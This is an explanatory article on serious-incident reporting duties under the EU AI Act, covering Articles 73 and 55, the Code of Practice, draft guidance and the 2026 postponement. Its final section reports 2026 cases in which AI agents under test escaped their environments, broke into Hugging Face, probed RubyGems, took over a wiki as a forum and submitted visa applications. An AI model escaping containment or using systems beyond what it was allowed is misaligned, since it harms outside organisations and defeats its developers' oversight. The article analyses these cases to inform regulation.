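# Serious incident reports and public complaints under the EU AI Act

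## The reporting duties written into the Act, 2021 to 2024

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages over several years. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, and has separate rules for the large models on which many AI products run. Most of these rules concern what a company must do before it sells a product, but two parts of the Act deal with what happens when a product in use goes wrong. One requires companies to report certain serious harms to regulators, and the other allows any person or organisation to complain to a regulator about a breach of the Act.

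A complainant rarely has the company's logs or test results. Much of what a regulator can learn about a harm therefore depends on the company's own report and on how the law defines the duty to report.

### Systems, models and the people responsible for them

*Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists 68 definitions, only a few of which matter for the reporting rules. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many different systems. A chatbot, for example, is an AI system built on a general-purpose language model.

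A system can be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or dispatching emergency services, or because it is a safety part of a product, such as a lift, that other EU laws listed in Annex I regulate. Among models, the heaviest duties apply to those with systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities or reach could cause harm across the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

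The provider is the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation, such as a hospital or an employer, that uses a system in its own work. A downstream provider builds its own system on a model, often one that another company made.

Each member state appoints one or more market surveillance authorities to check AI systems. These authorities can demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since July 2026 it has also supervised some AI systems, broadly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and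 Council's amending law that made this change, requires providers of high-risk systems in that group to report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office then passes the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred.

### From Article 62 to Article 73

The Commission proposed the law in April 2021 and put the reporting duty in Article 62. Providers of high-risk systems were to report serious incidents, and any malfunctions that breached fundamental-rights law, within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The proposal's definition of a serious incident included events that "might have led or might lead" to harm, so near misses counted.

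Both legislators then rewrote the reporting duty. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, removed near misses and brought fundamental rights into the definition of a serious incident. The Parliament wanted to cut the general time limit from 15 days to 72 hours. European Sources Online dates the Council's position to 6 December 2022, the Parliament's to 14 June 2023 and their informal deal to 9 December 2023. The final text, published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, moved the duty to Article 73. It kept the general limit of 15 days, added shorter limits for the most serious cases and left out near misses.

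The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists as the first aim of reporting an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns and risks. The final definition limits this aim because it covers only incidents in which somebody or something has already come to harm. EU law on medical devices kept the wider definition, so manufacturers must also report events that might have led to a death.

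The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added them, along with a second, much shorter reporting duty in Article 55.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any one of four harms:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, in its management or its operation;
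- (c) a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The thresholds for a serious incident are uneven. A disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, so a power cut that engineers repair overnight may well not count. Point (c) has no threshold of seriousness, so on a literal reading, unlawfully rejecting one job applicant is enough.

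The word "indirectly" matters a lot in practice because most high-risk systems advise a person who then decides. The law firm Latham & Watkins collected the Commission's draft examples in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). In one, an AI system gives a wrong medical analysis, a clinician acts on it, and the patient is harmed. The Commission counts the incident as reportable even though the harm came through the clinician's decision. It takes the same view of a bank that refuses a loan after a flawed AI assessment.

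The Act does not define "incident" or "malfunction". According to DLA Piper (2025), the draft guidance treats a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or to reach the performance levels in the provider's technical documentation, and an incident as, roughly, an unplanned deviation in how the system performs. These definitions alone do not settle whether a provider must report a harmful error that its documentation predicted. Suppose a system's documentation gives a 2% miss rate for urgent cases, and one of those misses kills someone. The provider could argue that the system performed as documented, so nothing reportable happened. An authority could answer that the miss was an unplanned deviation with a fatal result.

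### The procedure under Article 73

The provider reports a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report immediately after establishing a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The report also has a final deadline, counted in days from when the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer learns of the incident.

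The general time limit for reporting is 15 days, which applies to serious injury, damage to property or the environment, and most breaches of fundamental rights. If a person has died, the limit is 10 days, and the threshold for an immediate report is lower, because suspicion of a causal relationship is enough. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms, or is likely to harm, people's collective interests across several countries. It either involves residents of at least two member states other than those where the breach began or the responsible company is based, or occurs when the same operator commits the same kind of breach in at least three member states at once. A recruitment tool that rejects women in France, Spain and Poland would be a strong candidate.

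The rule for when the time limit starts is somewhat circular, because a serious incident is by definition one in which the AI system led to the harm. A provider that knows of a death but sees no connection with its product can argue that it is not yet aware of a serious incident, so no limit is running. An authority would probably reply that the outer limit is meant for precisely those providers that are still deciding what caused the harm. On either view, no limit starts for a provider that never hears of the harm.

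If time is short, the provider may send an incomplete first report and a complete one later. Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the authority. If the investigation involves altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, the provider must inform the authority first. Retraining a machine-learning system, for example, can remove the behaviour under investigation.

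Within seven days of receiving the report, the authority must take appropriate measures under the EU's general law on product safety checks, which can mean ordering a recall or withdrawal or banning sales. It must notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not it has acted. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect them, such as equality bodies.

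Two exceptions narrow these reporting duties considerably. Providers of some Annex III systems already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, so under Article 73 they need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins give operators under NIS 2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, as an example. The same restriction applies to AI in medical devices. If an AI diagnostic device contributes to a patient's death, the report goes through the medical-device system, and the authority responsible for the AI Act may not receive a separate one.

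### The deployer's part

A provider often cannot see what its product does at a customer's site, so Article 26(5) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Police forces and other law enforcement authorities may withhold sensitive operational data.

If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer instead. Under the draft guidance, a provider counts as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

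Under the Act, an authority should receive reports of the same event from both the provider and the deployer, but the deployer's duty begins only when it has identified a serious incident. Article 26(5) does not require the deployer to examine every death or refused loan for a possible AI cause.

### The single sentence for models

The Act sets out the whole reporting duty for models with systemic risk in one list item, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Providers must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities.

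Article 55 does not set reporting deadlines in days, although the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 later did. Article 55 also has no equivalent to Article 73's rules on preserving evidence or its seven-day deadline for the regulator to act.

The borrowed definition is a harder problem, because "serious incident" means an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, while Article 55 applies the term to companies whose product is a *model*. If a downstream provider's medical chatbot gives fatal advice, the incident occurs in the chatbot, and the company that made the underlying model may never hear of it. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to inform the provider of the system, but not the company that made the model. The definition also fits events at the model company badly. A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) has caused a grave security failure,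 but no system has malfunctioned and none of the four harms has yet followed.

### A worked example

Suppose a dispatch centre in Ghent, Belgium, uses an AI system in 2028 to rank emergency calls by urgency. A company in Munich provides the system, which it built on its own specialised model. The system is not a medical device. The example is set in 2028 because the rules for Annex III systems apply only from December 2027.

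On Thursday 2 March a man calls with chest pain. The system ranks the call as low priority, the dispatcher follows the ranking, and the man dies before the ambulance arrives.

| Date in March 2028 | Event | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | The dispatch centre reviews the call and finds the low ranking | The centre immediately informs the Munich company, then any importer or distributor and the Belgian authority |
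| Tuesday 7 | The company reads the message | The company is now aware, and its 10 days begin |
| Friday 10 | The company's engineers replay the call and suspect the ranking | The company reports to the Belgian authority at once, if necessary with an incomplete report; the authority notifies the Commission |
| Friday 17 | Ten days have passed since the company became aware | Last day for the company's report, whatever its engineers have found |
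| Friday 17 | Seven days have passed since the report of 10 March | Last day for the Belgian authority to take measures |

The report goes to Belgium, where the man died, not to Germany. The death must still be reported despite the dispatcher's decision, because the system indirectly led to it.

Some of these dates are open to argument. The ranking is blamed in the message of 6 March, so a strict authority could hold that the company suspected a link on 7 March and should have reported that day. The authority might also count from the day the centre became aware of the incident, which would move the deadline to 16 March. If the company never replied, the centre would have to report the incident itself, also by 16 March. If the man had survived with brain damage, the company would have had 15 days, until 22 March.

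All of this depends on the review of 6 March. If nobody at the centre looks at how the system ranked the call, neither organisation becomes aware of a serious incident. The man's family could still complain to the authority, but only if they knew that an AI system had ranked his call.

### Penalties

Latham & Watkins warn that failure to report carries fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Those are the figures in Article 99(4), but that paragraph applies only to breaches of the provisions it lists. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, these are Articles 16, 22 to 26, 31, 33, 34 and 50, in some cases only certain paragraphs of them. The list does not include Article 73, which contains the duty to report serious incidents.

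The Act does not attach the law firm's figure to Article 73 itself, but an authority could reach it indirectly through Article 16, which is on the list. Article 16 gathers the main obligations of providers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* includes a quality management system that complies with Article 17, which requires procedures for reporting serious incidents. A company with no such procedures is plainly exposed, but the case is harder if a company has good procedures and misses one report. Article 16 also covers the duty in Article 20 to inform authorities when a system presents a risk, and many failures to report a death would probably breach that duty too.

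Article 99(1) is the more certain basis, since it requires each member state to set penalties for any infringement of the Act. The penalty for a missed report may therefore vary by country. In 2026, Parliament and Council removed the doubt for systems under the AI Office by allowing the Office to impose the Article 99(4) fine for infringing any applicable provision, "including those not listed" there. For the same missed report, the AI Office could thus fine a company 3% of its turnover, while a national authority could fine it much less.

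Deployers are more clearly exposed to fines than providers. Article 26 is on the list of provisions that carry fines, so a private ambulance firm that fails to inform the provider of a fatal error risks the full fine. For a public dispatch centre like the one in Ghent, whether and how far fines apply depends on national law. For smaller companies, the full fine is the lower of the two amounts.

Supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority's request carries a separate fine of up to 7.5 million euros or 1% of turnover. The wording does not cover a misleading report that a provider files unprompted.

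*Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine model providers directly, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently infringing the Act's relevant provisions, including Article 55. Because Article 55 sets no reporting deadline, the Commission would first have to establish that a late report involved "undue delay".

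## Guidance, the Code of Practice and a postponement, 2025 to July 2026

On 10 July 2025, the Commission published the Code of Practice, a voluntary document in which independent experts set out one way for model companies to meet their duties. Article 55 began to apply to models with systemic risk on 2 August. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) contains ten commitments for companies that sign its Safety and Security chapter. Commitment 9 expands the Act's single sentence on incidents into a procedure with deadlines. The procedure covers a model's whole life, including development before release, so harm that a model causes during a company's internal tests can be reportable.

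### How signatories look for incidents

A model company often cannot observe the products that other firms build on its model. Measure 9.1 therefore requires signatories to review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also tell users, downstream providers and other third parties about direct channels for reporting incidents to the company or to regulators.

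A company could probably satisfy the Code without opening any reporting channel to the public. Signatories have to tell people about such channels only "if available", and Measure 3.5 lists anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws) only as examples to consider. The Code also cannot bind firms that have not signed it. If a downstream provider's medical chatbot gives fatal advice, the model company may now learn of the case from a newspaper, but the Code does not oblige the chatbot's provider to report it to the model company.

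Measure 3.5 creates one source of information outside the company's control. Unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions and those with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. These evaluators are more likely to find dangerous behaviour in tests than harm someone has already suffered.

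### What the reports contain and when they are due

Under Measure 9.2, the company's first report names the model and gives the incident's dates, the chain of events, the harm and its victims, and the available evidence of the model's involvement. The company also describes its response and recommends what the authorities should do. Later reports add related patterns from the company's monitoring and a root cause analysis, which covers the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. If the company does not yet have some of this information, it must state in the report what is missing.

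Measure 9.3 sets the deadline for the first report according to the type of harm:

| Result of the model's involvement | First report due within | Listed in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | No |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | Yes, though without the express mention of mental health |

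Three of these limits match those in Article 73, but the starting point differs. The Code counts days from when the signatory learns of its model's *involvement* in the incident, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. Suppose a company learns on 1 June that a man who died of an overdose had asked its chatbot about doses. On 20 June its engineers read the conversation and suspect that the answers contributed to his death. On a literal reading, the report was due on 11 June, before anyone suspected a causal link. The company would argue that until 20 June it knew of a death and a conversation, but not of an incident involving its model. The Code also allows delay in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

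Until an incident is resolved, the company must send an updated report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution, whereas Article 73 sets no deadline for a complete report. An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company decides this itself, at least at first. It may also include several similar incidents in the report on the first one, so the AI Office may receive fewer reports than there are incidents.

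Signatories must keep their records for at least five years. The Code explains that information about the causes of an incident may be lost or overwritten before the company learns of the incident, so tracking has to start beforehand. Commitment 9 has no equivalent to Article 73's rule that a provider must inform the authority before altering a system in a way that could affect the investigation.

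### Cybersecurity breaches and near misses

The five-day category fills a gap in the Act, whose definition of a serious incident does not clearly cover the theft of a model's weights. The Code covers cyberattacks, unauthorised access to weights, the removal of weights, and a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

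It is debatable whether the Code can extend the definition in this way. Its glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions where the two conflict, and the Act defines "serious incident". A signatory could therefore argue that the five-day limit applies only if a breach also causes one of the four harms. That reading would make the category almost redundant, since each of those harms already has its own deadline. The Code also directs signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The broader reading seems the better one for signatories, but it is harder to impose on other companies.

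The Code defines near misses as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A signatory does not have to report a near miss by itself, but data on near misses belongs in the report on a related serious incident. A near miss can also require a company to reassess its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risks. If the company updates the framework, it must give the AI Office the new version and an explanation of the changes within five business days. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss indirectly, after the company has decided to change its framework.

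### Signing, not signing and the report template

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act.

A company that does not sign the Code of Practice must still report serious incidents under Article 55, and it must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. If such a company reports a death after 40 days, the Commission cannot rely on the Code's ten-day limit on its own, but it might use the signatories' practice as a benchmark for "undue delay".

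Signing the Code of Practice does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act either. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In the 2026 amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council note that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity.

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for incident reports on these models. Its fields follow the information required by Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, so a company outside the Code that uses it would supply much the same facts as a signatory. The Commission wanted to make reporting consistent and transparent (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, 2025). Mainly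 regulators will see the reports, however, because the Act's confidentiality rules cover what companies send to the AI Office under the Code.

### The draft guidance on high-risk systems

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance for providers of high-risk systems by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November. It also published a report template. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists five sections in the template, including administrative information and data on the system.

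The draft treats an incident as the cause of a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or would probably not, have occurred without it. This matters when the person might have died anyway. In the Ghent example, the company could argue that the man's heart attack would have killed him even if an ambulance had left at once. The authority could answer that he would then at least have died later, or in hospital, so the low ranking caused the death in its concrete form.

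Indirect causes also count, and not only in medicine and lending. In one of the draft's examples, a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who remain. The European Commission would exclude harm that results from unexpected use or "unexpected errors by the system-users". Providers may well rely on this exclusion when a professional has followed a system's bad advice, but they should rarely succeed. The Act requires human overseers to guard against the tendency to over-rely on AI output, so such errors are hard to call unexpected.

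The threshold for health is fairly low. Serious harm includes a temporary impairment of a body function, a condition that requires a hospital stay and a serious psychological disease. The threshold for infrastructure is much higher. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption include damage that requires rebuilding, records that nobody can reliably restore, and a destroyed substation that would take years to replace. If the provider cannot tell within two days whether the disruption is irreversible, it should send an initial report.

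### One refused loan or a thousand

The draft departs furthest from the Act's wording on fundamental rights. The category in Article 3(49)(c) has no threshold of seriousness, unlike the other three, but the Commission would require reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". The draft's examples are a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, a credit system that excludes people with names from a certain region, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

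The Commission argues that the duty concerns *serious* incidents, and that without a filter, authorities would receive many reports that need no action. Both points are somewhat persuasive, since a national authority could hardly investigate every wrongly rejected job application. But guidance cannot amend the Act, and a court could hold that a single breach is enough to require a report.

The draft is also inconsistent. One of its examples of indirect causation is a person whose loan application fails because of a wrong credit assessment. This refusal fits none of the Act's other categories of harm, so it would have to count as a breach of fundamental rights, but a single refusal is not the large-scale breach that the draft requires.

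A test based on scale also depends on somebody comparing many decisions. A rejected applicant sees only one. The provider or the bank may have thousands, but if neither compares the results by ethnicity or gender, nobody may notice the pattern that would make the incident reportable.

### Overlap with other reporting laws

Under the Act, providers of systems covered by equivalent reporting laws report only breaches of fundamental rights. The draft applies this exception broadly, including to systems that help run electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic or digital infrastructure, because these sectors fall under NIS 2 and a separate directive on critical entities. It gives the example of a system that decides whose power to cut during shortages and uses a proxy for household income, so poor areas lose power more often. The provider would report the discrimination under Article 73, but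 a blackout caused by the same system would be reported to the authorities that handle infrastructure incidents.

This removes most of the systems likely to disrupt infrastructure, so the two-day limit for such disruptions would rarely apply. Elsewhere, however, the draft treats an irreversible disruption reported under NIS 2 as a serious incident under the AI Act too, without explaining how to reconcile the two statements. Several other passages are unfinished. The paragraph on medical devices introduces an example but gives only an ellipsis in brackets, and the Commission leaves parts of the overlap with other laws for a later date.

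### One system and one event

Critics objected that the draft assumes one system and one event. Its test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without an incident or malfunction in a particular AI system. Suppose a hospital uses one company's system to rank patients by urgency and another's to assign beds. Each performs as documented, but together they repeatedly leave the same kind of patient waiting too long. The test could in principle treat both systems as causes, since removing either one might have prevented the harm. In practice, each company sees only its own system and can say that it worked. The harm also builds up over months, so it is hard to say when either company became aware of an incident.

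The objection is weaker for discrimination, where the draft's examples involve patterns across many decisions, though each example still concerns a single system.

The Commission does not appear to have answered the objection or issued final guidance by early December 2026. Its November 2025 proposal to amend the Act still listed the guidance as under preparation. Latham & Watkins had expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, when Article 73 was due to start applying.

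### The postponement and Article 73

By then legislators had delayed most of the rules on high-risk systems. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply. The European Parliament and Council explained the delay mainly by saying that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

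The omnibus did not postpone Article 73. It leaves the text of that article unchanged, although a new paragraph in Article 75 redirects some providers' reports to the AI Office. The delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* makes the general point that obligations the omnibus does not specifically address keep their original dates. For incident reporting, the resulting timetable is uneven:

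| Provision | What it does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 73 | Requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 6 | Determines which systems are high-risk | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems; 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Article 17 | Requires providers to have procedures for reporting | The same dates as Article 6 |
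| Article 26(5) | Requires deployers to inform providers and authorities | The same dates as Article 6 |

Article 73 thus formally applies to providers of high-risk systems, but the article that determines which systems are high-risk does not yet apply. A provider can argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An authority might answer that Annex III already lists the uses in question and that the Act refers to "high-risk AI systems" sold before the new dates.

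The transitional rule in Article 111(2) gives the provider a stronger argument. The Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if the design changes significantly after those dates. The main exceptions are the bans on certain uses and the special rules for public authorities. An Annex III system in use in autumn 2026 was on the market before December 2027, so its provider has no enforceable duty under Article 73 for now, even if everybody agrees that the system is high-risk.

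This exemption can last well beyond December 2027. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. This gives companies a reason to launch early and to describe later updates as minor. Regardless of the exemption, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The death in Ghent in March 2028 would be reportable only if the company first sold its system after 2 December 2027 or had significantly changed the design since that date.

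The omnibus also removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 73. The Commission must write corresponding reporting requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, a narrower definition of a safety component excludes AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance, so fewer products will count as high-risk.

The National Law Review notes that the postponement did not delay the duties of model providers, and the Commission's power to fine them began on 2 August 2026. For at least 16 months after that, Article 55 is in practice the only part of the Act that requires companies to report serious incidents from ordinary use. If a hiring or credit system causes harm in that period, the authority will have to learn of it through another law's reporting duty, its own checks or a complaint.

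## The first reports and the incidents not reported, 2026

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got out of test environments at several companies and entered other organisations' computers. These cases were the first public test of Article 55. The companies were still testing the models involved, and it is disputed whether the Act covers such models.

### Four incidents

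Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that OpenAI was measuring how well two models could carry out cyberattacks and had turned off some safeguards for the test. The models were supposed to stay in a closed environment without internet access, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without being instructed to.

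OpenAI formally reported this incident to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026).

At the end of July Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, EU officials said that both companies had informed them before making public announcements. One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". Such a briefing is not the report that Article 55 requires, and it is unclear whether Anthropic also filed that report.

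The public learned of the other two cases through outsiders or the press. In early September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki as an improvised discussion forum. On 11 September, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, among other things. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious allegation.

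A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

| Incident | How it became public | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July; OpenAI identified its models on 21 July | Yes |
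| Anthropic's models and three organisations | Anthropic announced it at the end of July | Unclear; Anthropic briefed the Commission beforehand |
| OpenAI's agents and the German-language wiki | It emerged in early September | Disputed; apparently not before the case became public |
| OpenAI's agents and RubyGems | Independent researchers published it on 11 September | None by 18 September |

Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. On 7 September *The Brussels Times*, with the news agency Belga, cited a Commission spokesman who said that a report had arrived. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the case. The spokesman may have meant the Hugging Face report. Alternatively, OpenAI may have reported the wiki case late, and Euractiv may have missed this because it relied on an article it had published earlier in September. Either way, OpenAI seems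 to have reported the case only after it became public, if at all.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly, because the only case it is known to have reported was also the most serious. That is plausible, but OpenAI may also have learned of some incidents late. The date it first knew about the RubyGems incident is not public.

In July Arnold and Llerena listed questions that OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face breach had left open, including whether similar incidents had already occurred and should have alerted the company. The RubyGems incident suggests that at least one had, two months earlier. If OpenAI knew about it in May, a report then could have led the AI Office to ask about the company's test environments before the attack on Hugging Face.

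*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents breached and government evaluators. This does not show what regulators knew, because reports under the Act are confidential. In July, officials knew before the public did. In the RubyGems case, however, the AI Office still had no formal report a week after the researchers published their findings.

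### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes a test

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. If the exemption covers a model that escapes from a test, Article 55 does not apply and the company does not have to report the escape, even though the Code covers development before release.

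Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, believes the Act plainly does not apply to development and testing. The Act's structure gives this view some support. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describing the Act as "product legislation". The Act's duties depend on events such as placing a product on the market, which means supplying it for use in the EU as part of a business, and OpenAI did not supply its test models to Hugging Face.

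The exception for real-world testing does not clearly help the Commission either. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which describes a planned trial much better than an escape.

The Commission has given several answers about when the Act applies. It told MLex that internal use of a model, including tests like these, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. According to a Taiwanese news report, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026), an unnamed Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so its case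 would qualify.

These answers are hard to reconcile. If the duties apply throughout a model's life, it should not matter whether the model has escaped. The official's version is more cautious but has less support in the text, since the exemption depends on whether a company has placed a model on the market, not on whether the model has affected that market. It would also leave out incidents with no European victim, which can reveal as much about a company's controls as incidents in Europe. In October, for example, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

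The Commission has a stronger argument if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, because the exemption for activity before market placement would then be a poor defence for that model's actions. Arnold and Llerena name the two models in the Hugging Face case as GPT-5.6 Sol and "a powerful, unreleased model", which suggests that the first was already available. MLex, however, describes the models as unreleased.

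Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach does not give companies enough legal certainty. He thinks that the Act should be sufficient, but that legislators would have to update it if the exemption covered escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, rejects that reading of the exemption because it would create a "regulatory black hole". His argument draws on the Act's purpose, which a court may well give considerable weight. But the Act's wording favours the companies, at least for a model they have never released.

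### Whether a break-in is a serious incident

Even if the Act applies, an event is reportable only if it is a serious incident. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Hennis, a consultant, takes the opposing view in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026).

The dispute is easy to understand because the break-in at Hugging Face does not clearly fit any of the harms listed in Article 3(49). Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm to the company as limited and report no physical injury. A break-in at a company that hosts models is also unlikely to count as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The remaining categories are serious harm to property, which would depend on the damage and the cost of repairs, and a breach of EU obligations that protect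 fundamental rights, which might apply if an agent gained access to Europeans' personal data. Without evidence of either, the case for a report under the Act's definition is fairly weak.

The case is much stronger for companies that signed the Code, because its five-day category covers serious cybersecurity breaches without requiring any of the four harms. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and on a natural reading the category includes a break-in by a company's own model. If OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 16 July, its report was due by 21 July, the day the incident became public. OpenAI could still object that the Code cannot widen the Act's definition, but it would have to explain why it signed a document containing that category.

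This also shows why later incidents may go unreported even if the Hugging Face case was reportable. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, there was no breach, and if the researchers are right that an attempt failed, it was arguably a near miss, which signatories do not have to report by itself. The wiki incident is even further from the Act's definition, and *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) concludes that it fell below the threshold. Agents that take over a stranger's website to use as a forum have plainly escaped their developer's control, but a company can say with some justification that nobody suffered serious harm.

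A company that has not signed the Code has even more discretion over whether to report an incident. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, mentions hacking incidents that involved models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta is not a signatory, so the Commission would have to show that an incident with one of its models met the Act's own definition of a serious incident.

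Arnold and Llerena find a similar problem in California, New York and Illinois, whose laws share a definition of an incident with four categories. Three require actual harm, and the fourth requires both deception by the model and a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They say it is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach met that test, and California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold. The EU duty is therefore probably broader for companies that signed the Code.

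### OpenAI's framework and later disclosures

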